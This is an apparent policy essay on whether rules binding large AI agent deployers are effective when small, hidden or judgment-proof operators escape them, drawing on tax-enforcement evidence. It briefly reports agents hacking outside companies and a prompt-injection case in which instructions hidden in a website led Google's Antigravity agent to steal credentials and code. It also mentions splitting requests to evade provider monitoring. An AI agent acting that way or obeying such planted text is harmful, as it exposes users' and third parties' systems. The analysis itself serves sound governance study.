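# Whether rules on AI agent deployers work if they bind large firms and miss small operators

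## AI agents, their deployers and the rules that bind them

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and private people use them for everyday chores. When an agent does damage, a court has to find a person or organisation to hold responsible, since nobody can fine or imprison a program. One candidate is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and is answerable for its use.

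Rules on deployers face the old problem that some of those they cover are hard to trace. A regulator can find a bank that runs ten thousand agents, write to it and fine it, but may never notice someone who runs three on a rented server. That person is a small operator, meaning an individual or small organisation that runs agents and that a regulator would struggle to identify or sanction.

### Why a ban on the software would be hard to enforce

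Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 described an agent as a model that makes decisions plus surrounding software that deals with the outside world. The surrounding software can be very short. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that researchers at Princeton and Stanford released in 2025, is about a hundred lines of Python. The software sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns either a request to use a tool, such as opening a page or running a command, or a notice that the work is finished. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record, sends everything back to the model and repeats the process. Full autonomy requires no extra code, because the programmer only has to leave out the line that asks a person for approval.

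A ban on agent software would have to cover a file that a student can write in an afternoon from parts found in many harmless programs. A government could force a well-known project offline, but its users would keep their copies. Models are easier to control because training one takes a great deal of money and running a strong one takes powerful hardware. The firms that supply the model and whoever runs the agent are therefore more promising targets for lawmakers.

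### From the developer to the deployer

A self-employed bookkeeper, for example, might want an agent to chase unpaid invoices. She chooses a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek is the developer, the organisation that trains the model an agent runs on. It offers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Her laptop is too weak for that, so she pays an inference host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. The agent software, the program with the loop in it, is OpenClaw, which she installs on a rented server. Her agent is therefore self-hosted, meaning that the controlling software runs on the user's own machine or rented server, whatever model it calls. She is the deployer because she gave the agent the password to her email account and told it what to do.

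In a larger business, the chain of parties involved is longer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, adds the vendor who packages a model into a product and the employee who launches an agent, sometimes without the knowledge of the IT or legal department. Each party has reasons to blame the next. According to the guide, one of the biggest builders of agents has rewritten its commercial terms so that the business customer is "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

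*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) makes a principled case for putting the deployer in charge. The developer knows the model best, but only the deployer knows its own contracts, customers and internal approvals and bears the full consequences of a particular action. This is persuasive for the deployers Wang has in mind, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, which have approval procedures to follow and a lot to lose. It is less persuasive for the bookkeeper, who has no compliance staff, and not persuasive at all for a thief, who bears the consequences of his agent's actions only if he is caught.

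Which companies stand between a small operator and a regulator depends on where the model runs.

Some small operators use a commercial model account, so their agent sends every step to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a cloud company that resells the developer's model. The account provider has the operator's payment details, can scan the traffic for abuse and can close the account. Model access is a chokepoint, meaning a service that many actors depend on and few firms supply, so a rule that binds the provider can reach these operators indirectly.

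Others, like the bookkeeper, use an open-weight model on an inference host. The host also has their payment details and handles their traffic, but the model's developer cannot see what they do with the model and has no account to close. Since several hosts can offer the same model, a customer turned away by one can try another, abroad if necessary. This movement of activity from actors bound by a rule to actors who are not is called displacement.

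The remaining small operators run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Once they have the model file, no company receives their prompts or can switch the model off. The other firms still involved are the seller of the graphics processors, the internet provider, and the email services, banks and websites on which the agent acts. These firms may notice what the agent does to them, but they know little about what is driving it. The largest open-weight models need a server full of expensive chips, which limits what operators can run on their own hardware. They can rent such a server by the hour, but that again involves a cloud company, which has billing records.

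A self-hosted agent can belong to any of these groups, since the term describes only where the controlling software runs. Someone who runs OpenClaw on an old laptop through an Anthropic account is as visible to Anthropic as any other customer. So we can't tell how many operators are out of reach from the number of self-hosted agents alone.

### Whom present rules reach

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months.

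These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU safety laws, or if it is meant for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The bookkeeper is a deployer because she uses her agent for work. But chasing invoices is not among the eight areas, so Article 26 doesn't apply to her, and it wouldn't apply to a multinational using the same agent for the same job.

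The EU AI Act's high-risk obligations do not yet apply to anyone. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight high-risk areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Other parts of the Act already bind deployers. Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and since August 2026 Article 50 has required deployers to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system is reading their emotions. Neither has much bearing on a bookkeeper's invoices. The duties on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, fall on the models' providers. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that only model providers must address the risk that criminals will misuse agents, while those who build agents on top of the models face general cybersecurity requirements.

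Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the American statute closest to the European design. As signed, it required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from having to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments, if they did not train the system on their own data. Legislators later moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a rewrite, so the June date does not reliably show what a Colorado deployer must do in December 2026.

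Other states use revenue thresholds but apply them to developers. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to developers and uses a revenue threshold. Neither law covers a retailer with $50 billion in sales and a thousand agents unless it trains frontier models itself. Several federal proposals also focus on frontier developers, including the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and a draft that Anthropic circulated among congressional offices in October. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53.

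Dickinson Wright's guide lists many older rules that still apply to American deployers of any size. Agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of the person using it, and an agent that clicks "I agree" has probably made a contract for its owner. Negligence law covers a deployer who should have known better. Hacking law is harder to apply because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is largely about people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that one provision, section 1030(a)(5)(B), contains a recklessness standard, which might catch a company that deliberately disables an agent's guardrails and leaves it connected to the internet. But that standard applies only to the damage. The unauthorised access must still be intentional, and Dickinson Wright doubts that prosecutors could easily prove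 intent against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to close that gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, after agents belonging to OpenAI and other large firms had broken into outside companies' systems. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. "Operator" is the bill's word for roughly what other statutes in this area call a deployer. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either. If the summary is accurate, a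 prosecutor would need to prove that the operator knew the agent was running, which is much easier than proving that the operator meant it to break in. Much would still depend on what it means for an agent, which has no state of mind that a court recognises, to cause damage "recklessly".

MeriTalk's summary of the bill mentions no size threshold, so a bookkeeper could fall under it if her agent broke into a client's accounts to get a missing invoice number. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley wrote that users who deploy agents recklessly would be liable too. The sponsors' speeches are mostly about the heads of large AI companies. Murphy said that the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time".

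The bill has not become law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while MeriTalk and Dickinson Wright describe it as announced. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, alongside a House bill with a similar aim, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and the senators would have to start again. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe those majorities as eager to act on AI but undecided on how. The president has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

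### Exempt, hidden or beyond punishment

A rule on deployers can miss some operators because the law exempts them. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes hobbyists, and Colorado's legislators excused a firm of twelve people from most of the paperwork. Such exemptions are usually deliberate, because compliance costs burden small firms more. They are also the easiest gap to see and fix, because a legislature can lower a threshold by amending a number.

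Concealment is a different problem, because the law may fully cover an operator whose identity nobody knows. Large organisations face this internally when an employee runs an agent that the legal department doesn't know about. The problem is worse outside them, because the owner of a website under attack from an agent sees only a network address and the agent's behaviour. Lowering a revenue threshold wouldn't reveal the operator, but identification rules might. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, CyberScoop reports. That could work well for commercial products, but an operator who writes his own hundred-line loop and runs his own model has no provider to do the linking.

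Authorities can find some people but can't punish them. Some live in countries that won't extradite them, and others have no money to pay a civil judgment. In other cases, prosecutors can't prove the state of mind that the offence requires. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), legal experts say that criminal cases over autonomous hacks would face an extremely high burden. In the same article, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that the bureau should pursue those who create models in order to commit crimes, but can't punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters and passes on. Under that policy, the lawful developer of an open-weight model is safe from prosecution over what others make of it, so enforcement depends on reaching the person who altered it. A former Federal Trade Commission official told the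 panel that Keith covered, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," which is a serious threat mainly to people who have a company.

One person can fall into several of these gaps. Hacking is a crime for everyone, so a ransomware gang has no exemption, but its members are hidden and mostly abroad. Abolishing every small-firm exemption would not help a legislature reach them. The hobbyist with a commercial account is exempt from the European rules but easy to trace through the company that bills him. The actors a rule does not reach in practice, for whatever reason, are its tail. Its coverage is the share of the activity carried out by the actors it does reach.

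Rules on the deployers of AI agents will cover large, visible firms best. Is that enough to prevent most of the serious harm, or do small operators cause the worst of it?

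## The two arguments and what each assumes

### Why reaching the large firms might be enough

The view that rules on large firms are enough draws on a debate about the internet in the 1990s. Many internet pioneers believed that national law would hardly matter online because a publisher could always move to another country. Swire (1998), in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, used a metaphor to explain where they were right and wrong. Elephants are organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful and thick-skinned but can't hide, so they will probably have to comply with whatever laws the country passes. Mice are small and mobile, like a pornography site that reopens as soon as its host removes it. Among deployers of AI agents, a bank with ten thousand agents is an elephant, and a man who runs three on a rented server is a mouse.

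In *Elephants and mice revisited*, Swire (2005) returned to the list of problems he had drawn up in 1998. Online sales to consumers abroad had been a central worry then, but they had caused few conflicts between national laws in court, largely thanks to self-regulation and similar arrangements. Cybercrime had barely figured on the list but was a serious problem by 2005. The hackers and virus writers behind it were mice, and Swire remarked that it is hard to stop one mouse and that there is rarely only one. Each side of the dispute about agents can find support here, since the elephants caused less trouble than Swire had expected and the mice caused more.

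However, a government does not always have to catch offenders to control what they do. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, accepted that a country can usually enforce its laws only against people who live or own assets there, people it can extradite, and people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgments. But offenders abroad depend on people and equipment at home. A government can penalise the local customers of an offshore site, order internet providers to block it, or regulate the financial firms that handle its payments. Some customers will get round these obstacles, but "regulation need not be perfect in this sense to be effective", Goldsmith wrote. He considered a rule effective if it made an activity difficult or expensive enough to bring it under acceptable control, and he conceded that whether a rule could do this would vary with the technology and the context.

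For AI agents, the local equipment includes model accounts, inference hosts and rented servers. If hosts had to check their customers' identities, some fraudsters would get through with false papers, but others would give up because the extra trouble would make their agents unprofitable. Someone who wants to cause a disaster isn't seeking profit and may put up with a great deal of trouble. Making misuse harder therefore works better against fraud than against deliberate disasters. "Acceptable control" is also a much looser standard for fraud than for bioweapons.

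Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, gives an example of a rule that works well enough without working perfectly. Shops keep most children from buying pornography because shopkeepers can usually recognise a child, even one in disguise. For a child, buying it is "hard, not impossible". Website operators can't see their visitors, so the same rule is much harder to apply online. Lessig sketched a law under which browsers would offer a children's mode that tells every site the user is a minor, and sites would have to block those users from adult material. He thought enforcement would be easy in a world where two companies produced 90 per cent of browsers and were "too prominent to hide".

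A website that receives a request from an agent can't tell whether the agent works for a hospital or a thief. Lawmakers could require the few large model providers to supply a signal of that kind too. But the parallel is weak in one respect, because the parents who set up the children's mode want it to work and can lock it with a password. A thief sets up his own agent, and if the model runs on his own machine, he will leave out any signal that might give him away.

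In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose focusing regulation on the largest AI developers. Their rules would apply to a company as a whole rather than to a particular model or use. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. A firm might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and it would be easy to notice in such a small group. A high threshold also spares start-ups and lets a government with few technical experts use them where it needs them most.

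Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of spreading duties across everyone who uses AI. They criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. The burden of covering more deployers would fall mostly on harmless people.

Their proposal binds developers and affects deployers only through the controls that developers put on their own products. That may be an advantage. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, because providers decide when to release a capability and who may use it. Binding a few developers could therefore cover every small operator with an account, though not those who run open-weight models.

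Another argument is that the largest firms are themselves the main danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a frontier system on which hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely. Even if the underlying model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe, an attack on that system could make countless others fail, which no hobbyist's agent could cause.

### Why the operators out of reach might matter more

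Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the main objection to their own proposal. Dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, which many bad actors could then use to build biological weapons. They think rules on the leading firms would still be necessary then, but might not be adequate. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

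Ball and Ramakrishnan consider some options. Lawmakers could write separate rules for the next group of firms, but that works only while the group is small. Lawmakers could also restrict who may use or possess powerful models, but this would seriously limit personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are most confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attack, which works without anyone having to find the attacker first.

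They argue that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its abilities. Their example is OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. The example also makes the problem look pressing, because it suggests that abilities only the largest models have today may soon be available in much cheaper ones.

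Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar objection to two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place their heavier duties on large developers. They see merit in this approach because it avoids the difficulty of deciding in advance which systems are risky, but they warn that it may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations develop or deploy. An agent's risk depends heavily on the tools, permissions and surroundings it is given. A firm of five people can connect an agent to a hospital's network, for example, so the size of the company that trained the model is a poor indicator of these factors.

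In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this worry, in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. Law and conscience would restrain almost everyone, but among billions of people a few would want mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". He concludes that a civilisation with such a technology would very probably suffer devastation unless it had extremely effective preventive policing, and he acknowledges that the surveillance this requires would itself be dangerous.

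Bostrom's thesis is conditional, so anyone who applies it to AI agents still has to show that an agent could give one person that much destructive power and that a person of ordinary means could get such an agent. If agents only make theft and harassment easier, a society can tolerate a few determined offenders, as it does now.

A more ordinary danger comes from people who mean no harm but have little to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed their incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a man with $20,000 runs an agent that has a 5 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage to a client's systems. A safeguard that costs $5,000 would lower the chance to 1 per cent, preventing $40,000 of expected damage. But because the man can't lose more than he owns, the safeguard would save him only $800 in expected liability, so he goes without it. A company with $100 million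 would buy it, because it could be made to pay for all the damage.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave two reasons to prefer safety rules in advance to damages afterwards. Whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay, and may escape a lawsuit. Safety rules help with a poor operator whom a regulator can find and inspect, but not much with a hidden one, who can ignore a rule as easily as a lawsuit. Large firms may also be unable to pay, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns.

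The two groups are also less separate than the argument makes them seem. Gardhouse and colleagues describe attackers who hid instructions in a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code. The attackers may well have been out of the law's reach, but the agent came from one of the world's largest firms. A duty on Google to make its agents resist such tricks could thwart thieves whom regulators will never identify.

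### Harm that adds up

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Many harms are the sum of a large number of small ones, as with unpaid income tax, where no single evader ruins the treasury. For a harm of this kind, four quantities determine how much a rule on deployers removes:

- c is coverage, the share of activity carried out by actors whom the rule reaches.
- e is the fraction by which the rule cuts harm among the actors who stay covered.
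- d is displacement, here the fraction of covered activity that moves out of reach and remains as harmful as it was.
- k is the hazard of tail activity relative to covered activity. Hazard means the expected harm from one unit of activity, such as a task that an agent performs.

Let each unit of covered activity cause one unit of harm. Before the rule, covered actors cause c units in total and the tail causes (1−c)·k. Once the rule is in force, a fraction d of the covered activity leaves, so c·(1−d) stays, and the rule removes a fraction e of the harm from what stays. The fraction of all harm removed is therefore

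c·e·(1−d) / (c + (1−c)·k).

Suppose a rule covers 90 per cent of agent activity and cuts the harm from that activity by 80 per cent. These figures, like all the others below, are illustrative, not estimates.

| Hazard of tail activity (k) | Harm removed, no displacement | Harm removed, a tenth displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as covered) | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 51% | 46% |
| 20 | 25% | 22% |

If small operators' agents are no more harmful, task for task, than a bank's, the rule removes almost three-quarters of the harm, and losing a tenth of the covered activity lowers that share by only seven percentage points. If small operators' agents are twenty times as harmful per task, the same rule removes about a quarter. Small operators then account for a tenth of the activity but 69 per cent of the harm, so even a rule that stopped covered firms from doing any harm would remove only 31 per cent.

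Someone who believes the coverage argument will expect k to be low. Large firms connect their agents to valuable systems and can repeat one mistake across millions of customers, while the bookkeeper's agent can only spoil her own invoices and annoy a few clients. k might even be below 1, and at 0.5 the rule would remove 76 per cent. Someone on the other side will expect k to be high, because the tail includes people like Shavell's man with $20,000 and criminals who intend harm and so choose to stay hidden. The tail also includes a great many careful hobbyists, so k is an average over very different operators. A few gangs could make it high even if nearly everyone else in the tail were harmless.

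The two sides also disagree about d, and the formula's treatment of it favours the rule. The formula assumes that the activity that leaves is, on average, as harmful as covered activity overall. But a customer who moves to a foreign host because his old one has started to ask questions is unlikely to be typical. If k is again 1, but the tenth of covered activity that leaves had caused half of the covered harm, the rule removes 36 per cent of all harm instead of 65. The formula also assumes that activity becomes no more harmful after it moves, which may be untrue if the new host does less to stop abuse.

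However, displacement would have to be severe for the rule to do more harm than good. If a tenth of the activity leaves, as is typical, that tenth would have to become more than eight times as harmful as before to cancel the rule's benefit.

Counts of agent traffic can help to establish c, but they don't measure how much harm each visit causes. The value of c can also change. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, that a measure that decentralises the AI industry may make enforcement harder. A government might have good reasons to subsidise small developers and open-weight models to weaken the power of a few companies, but doing so could lower the coverage of its own rules.

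When k is high, tightening the rules on firms that already comply achieves little. With k = 20 and no displacement, the rule removes 25 per cent of the harm, and making it perfect for covered firms would raise that to 31 per cent. If the government instead left the rule as it was and put a duty on inference hosts that cut the harm from half of the tail's activity by 40 per cent, the total would rise to 39 per cent. A weak measure that reaches the tail can therefore remove more harm than perfecting the rule for covered firms. Anyone who expects a high k has good reason to take Goldsmith's indirect regulation seriously, even if some operators evade it.

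### Harm that one actor can cause alone

One operator acting alone could cause a disaster that nobody could undo, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Fractions of harm are the wrong measure for such a disaster, because what matters is whether anyone at all succeeds. Suppose N operators are out of reach and each independently has a probability p of causing the disaster in a given year. The chance that a particular operator does not cause it is 1−p, so the chance that none of them does is (1−p)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1−(1−p)^N.

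Suppose the chance p that any one operator out of reach of the rules causes the disaster in a given year is 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 such operators, the chance of a disaster that year is about 63 per cent. If new rules bring nine-tenths of them under effective control, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The rules are very worthwhile even though any of the remaining 10,000 operators could still cause the disaster.

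If p is instead 1 in 10,000, a disaster is close to certain with 100,000 operators, and the same cut to 10,000 still leaves a chance of about 63 per cent. The government has done just as much work for a much smaller improvement, and no society would accept the remaining risk.

The outcome depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, which is roughly the number of disasters to expect in a year. Cutting that number from ten to one still leaves a disaster more likely than not, while cutting it from one to a tenth removes most of the danger. Bostrom's thought experiment describes a world in which the number starts so high that ordinary enforcement can't lower it enough. A person can accept his reasoning about that world and still think that, with AI agents, p is tiny and a smaller tail makes people much safer.

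If nothing else changes, a 10 per cent chance each year becomes a chance of about 65 per cent over ten years. In that case a smaller tail mainly delays the harm, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. They could lower p by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA or the protection of power grids, so that each attempt is less likely to succeed. A tenfold reduction in p lowers the risk by almost exactly as much as a tenfold reduction in N, which is a strong argument for the investment in resilience that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But p can also rise. Gardhouse and colleagues note that advanced agents already let people with less technical skill carry out cyberattacks they previously couldn't, and if models keep improving, each remaining operator may become more dangerous every year.

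The assumption that operators succeed or fail independently is doubtful, because many of them will use the same models and published methods. Suppose a method has a one-in-five chance of working and, if it works, gives each operator a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster. The average p is still 1 in 100,000. But the chance of a disaster with 100,000 operators is about 20 per cent instead of 63, because there is a four-in-five chance that the method works for nobody. Cutting the number of operators to 10,000 lowers the chance of a disaster to about 8 per cent, a much smaller reduction than the simple formula implies.

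A more serious problem is that operators differ. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 are hobbyists who pose no danger, and that the other 10,000 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster. The average is again 1 in 100,000, and the overall chance is again about 63 per cent. Suppose a registration scheme then brings in the hobbyists, who have no reason to hide, and misses everybody else. The number of unregistered operators falls by nine-tenths, but the chance of a disaster is still about 63 per cent. To lower it, the government has to reach the dangerous operators. A size threshold doesn't help with that, but a model provider or inference host that watches its traffic for signs of an attack might be able to identify some of them.

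## Income tax: third-party reporting and small businesses

A tax authority has far more taxpayers than inspectors, and each taxpayer knows more about their own income than any official does. Most governments deal with this by requiring the firms that pay people to report those payments. This is an encouraging precedent for reaching small operators of AI agents through a few large companies.

### How an employer collects its workers' tax

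Each time a large hospital pays a nurse, it estimates the income tax she owes on her wages, deducts it and sends it to the tax authority. This is called withholding, and it means she never holds the money. After the end of the year, the hospital also tells the authority what it paid her and how much tax it deducted, and gives her a copy. This is called third-party reporting, because the information comes from someone other than the taxpayer. The nurse then files a return, and receives a refund if the hospital deducted more than she owes for the year or pays the difference if it deducted less. If she declares a lower wage than the hospital reported, the authority can find the mismatch by comparing two numbers, so she would need the hospital's help to cheat.

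Her bank reports the interest on her savings too, but in the United States it usually deducts no tax. She could still fail to pay, but she could hardly deny earning the interest. If she also treats private patients for cash at weekends, nobody reports that income. Unless the tax authority audits her, it will know only what she declares, which makes this income harder to tax than her interest.

Firms hand over 85 to 90 per cent of tax revenue in India and most OECD countries. Besides the tax on their employees' wages, this includes the tax on their own profits and the sales taxes they add to their prices. Cui (2017) argues in *Taxation without Information* that economists have exaggerated the importance of third-party reporting, in which firms tell the tax authority what someone else earned. Corporations declare their profits from their own accounts, and a firm that pays value-added tax sends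 the authority totals, not a list of its transactions. Third-party reporting is common only for wages and for passive income such as interest and dividends. So although governments depend heavily on firms, the 85 to 90 per cent figure does not measure how much revenue depends on third-party reporting.

### What the American figures show

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, estimates that taxpayers owed $4,635 billion for tax year 2022 and paid 85 per cent of it voluntarily and on time (*Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022*, 2024). The other $696 billion is the gross tax gap. The IRS expected to collect $90 billion of it through late payments and enforcement, which leaves a net gap of $606 billion.

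How much income people misreport depends heavily on whether someone else also reports it. The rates below are for tax years 2014 to 2016 and come from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023). The dollar amounts are from the 2022 projection.

| Income | What the payer does | Share misreported, 2014–2016 | Tax lost, 2022 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Reports it and withholds tax | 1% | $9 billion |
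| Pensions, interest, dividends and similar | Reports it | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income and similar | Reports little or nothing | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains, on which the IRS receives some reports, account for another $71 billion. Sole proprietors outside farming, who run a business in their own name, account for $117 billion of the $179 billion in the last row.

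The steady payment rate of 85 per cent in the 2022 projection is little evidence that taxpayers' behaviour had not changed, although the IRS (2024) presented it as a sign of this. Most of the projection assumes that people went on reporting their income as they had in 2014 to 2016.

The 55 per cent also depends partly on a statistical model. Auditors miss a lot of hidden income, so the IRS raises its raw results to roughly what it thinks its most successful auditors would have found. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* (2023) cites independent research finding that this adjustment about tripled the estimates of unreported income for 2006 to 2013, mainly for the less visible sources. But even if the true rate were a third of the official one, it would be about 18 per cent, still far above the 1 per cent for wages.

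The table doesn't prove that reporting makes people honest. A plumber's accounts are more complicated than a nurse's, and nobody knows how much of the tax gap comes from honest mistakes. Some people may also choose self-employment because it lets them hide income. Nor do the rates show that the self-employed are more dishonest by nature, because the IRS measured the rates with withholding already in force. In the earlier formula, a large e could produce the contrast as easily as a high k.

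### Experiments in Denmark and Costa Rica

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence. It analyses a field experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, a representative sample of people who file income tax returns. Inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the sample and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

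The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported and substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Third parties reported most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest, mostly because people were unable to cheat rather than unwilling. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

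The Danish experiment, however, randomly assigned audits and letters, not whose income a third party would report, so comparing the two kinds of income still means comparing different activities. Cui makes the same criticism of most research on third-party reporting, arguing that it fails to establish cause and effect.

A later study from Costa Rica answers part of that complaint, at least for withholding. In *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2022) studied a scheme run through credit- and debit-card companies. When a customer pays a shop by card, the card company reports the sale to the tax authority and sends it a small part of the price as an advance on the shop's sales tax. The shop can later deduct everything withheld from its tax bill. Under the standard economic theory of evasion, the withholding rate should make no difference, because the shop owes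 the same tax and the authority has the same information whatever the rate.

In August 2011 the government stopped basing each firm's withholding rate on how much value the firm added to what it bought, and started basing it on the share of the firm's sales made within Costa Rica. Some firms' rates went up and others' stayed the same. The government announced the change only a few weeks ahead and calculated the new rates from old tax returns, so firms had no chance to arrange a lower one. The two groups' tax payments had moved together before the change, so the unaffected firms are a good guide to what would have happened without the reform.

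Doubling the withholding rate raised sales tax payments from affected firms by 32 per cent and total sales tax revenue by 8 per cent. About half of the effect arose because many firms never claimed credit for all the money withheld from them, and the unclaimed share rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The other half came from firms that declared 21 per cent more tax, entirely because they claimed smaller credits for tax on their own purchases.

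Brockmeyer and Hernandez think that withholding made these firms believe the authority was watching them more closely. The audit rate had not changed, but declared tax rose most among firms that had never faced withholding before and firms that had previously declared too little. This seems to me a plausible explanation of the second half, the rise in declared tax. The first half, the unclaimed money, is harder to interpret because some of it may be tax that the firms didn't owe, so the 32 per cent doesn't measure only reduced cheating.

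Shops could have escaped the reporting by asking customers for cash, but their use of card machines hardly changed, presumably because a shop that refuses cards loses customers. Small operators of AI agents might accept checks from a model provider for a similar reason, depending on how much worse the alternatives are.

Other firms have shifted their cheating from items on the tax return that the authority could check to items it couldn't. In Ecuador, third-party reporting led firms to declare 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue (Carrillo and colleagues, 2017, cited in Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of the GST on Corporate Tax Evasion*). Some of those costs may have been real. But *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion* (2023), also by Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, describes a similar shift in India, based on signs of fraud in firms' accounts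 after a national sales tax reform extended third-party reporting. The firms hid less revenue and overstated more of the costs that nobody could verify. Similarly, an operator whose model provider watches for signs of an attack could send the provider only harmless-looking requests and run the revealing steps on his own model.

### Staying below the threshold

Many tax authorities have a special office for their largest taxpayers, and firms may change their behaviour to avoid it. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2018 study of Spain by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez. An unusual number of firms gathered just below the size at which a national office starts to monitor them. Firms above that size reported a value-added tax base 20 per cent higher than firms below it. Firms below it were avoiding closer monitoring, though some may have actually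 stayed small while others may only have declared less than they sold.

Deployers of AI agents could get under a threshold more easily than a Spanish manufacturer could. A company can divide its agents among several subsidiaries without closing a factory or turning away customers. It would be even easier to keep an exemption for firms with few employees, like the one Colorado enacted in 2024, because companies often use agents for work they would otherwise hire people to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators would notice such tricks among five to ten frontier developers, but that argument doesn't extend to thousands of deployers.

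A government can also respond by moving the threshold down. In the mid-2000s Indonesia took the several hundred largest corporate taxpayers in each of its 19 main tax regions out of the ordinary tax offices and gave them to new "medium taxpayer offices". These had four to five times as many staff per firm. Basri and colleagues compared the firms that moved with firms in the same regions that had paid similar amounts of tax and had similar revenue in 2005. (Chatib Basri was Indonesia's finance minister in 2013 and 2014, after the reform.)

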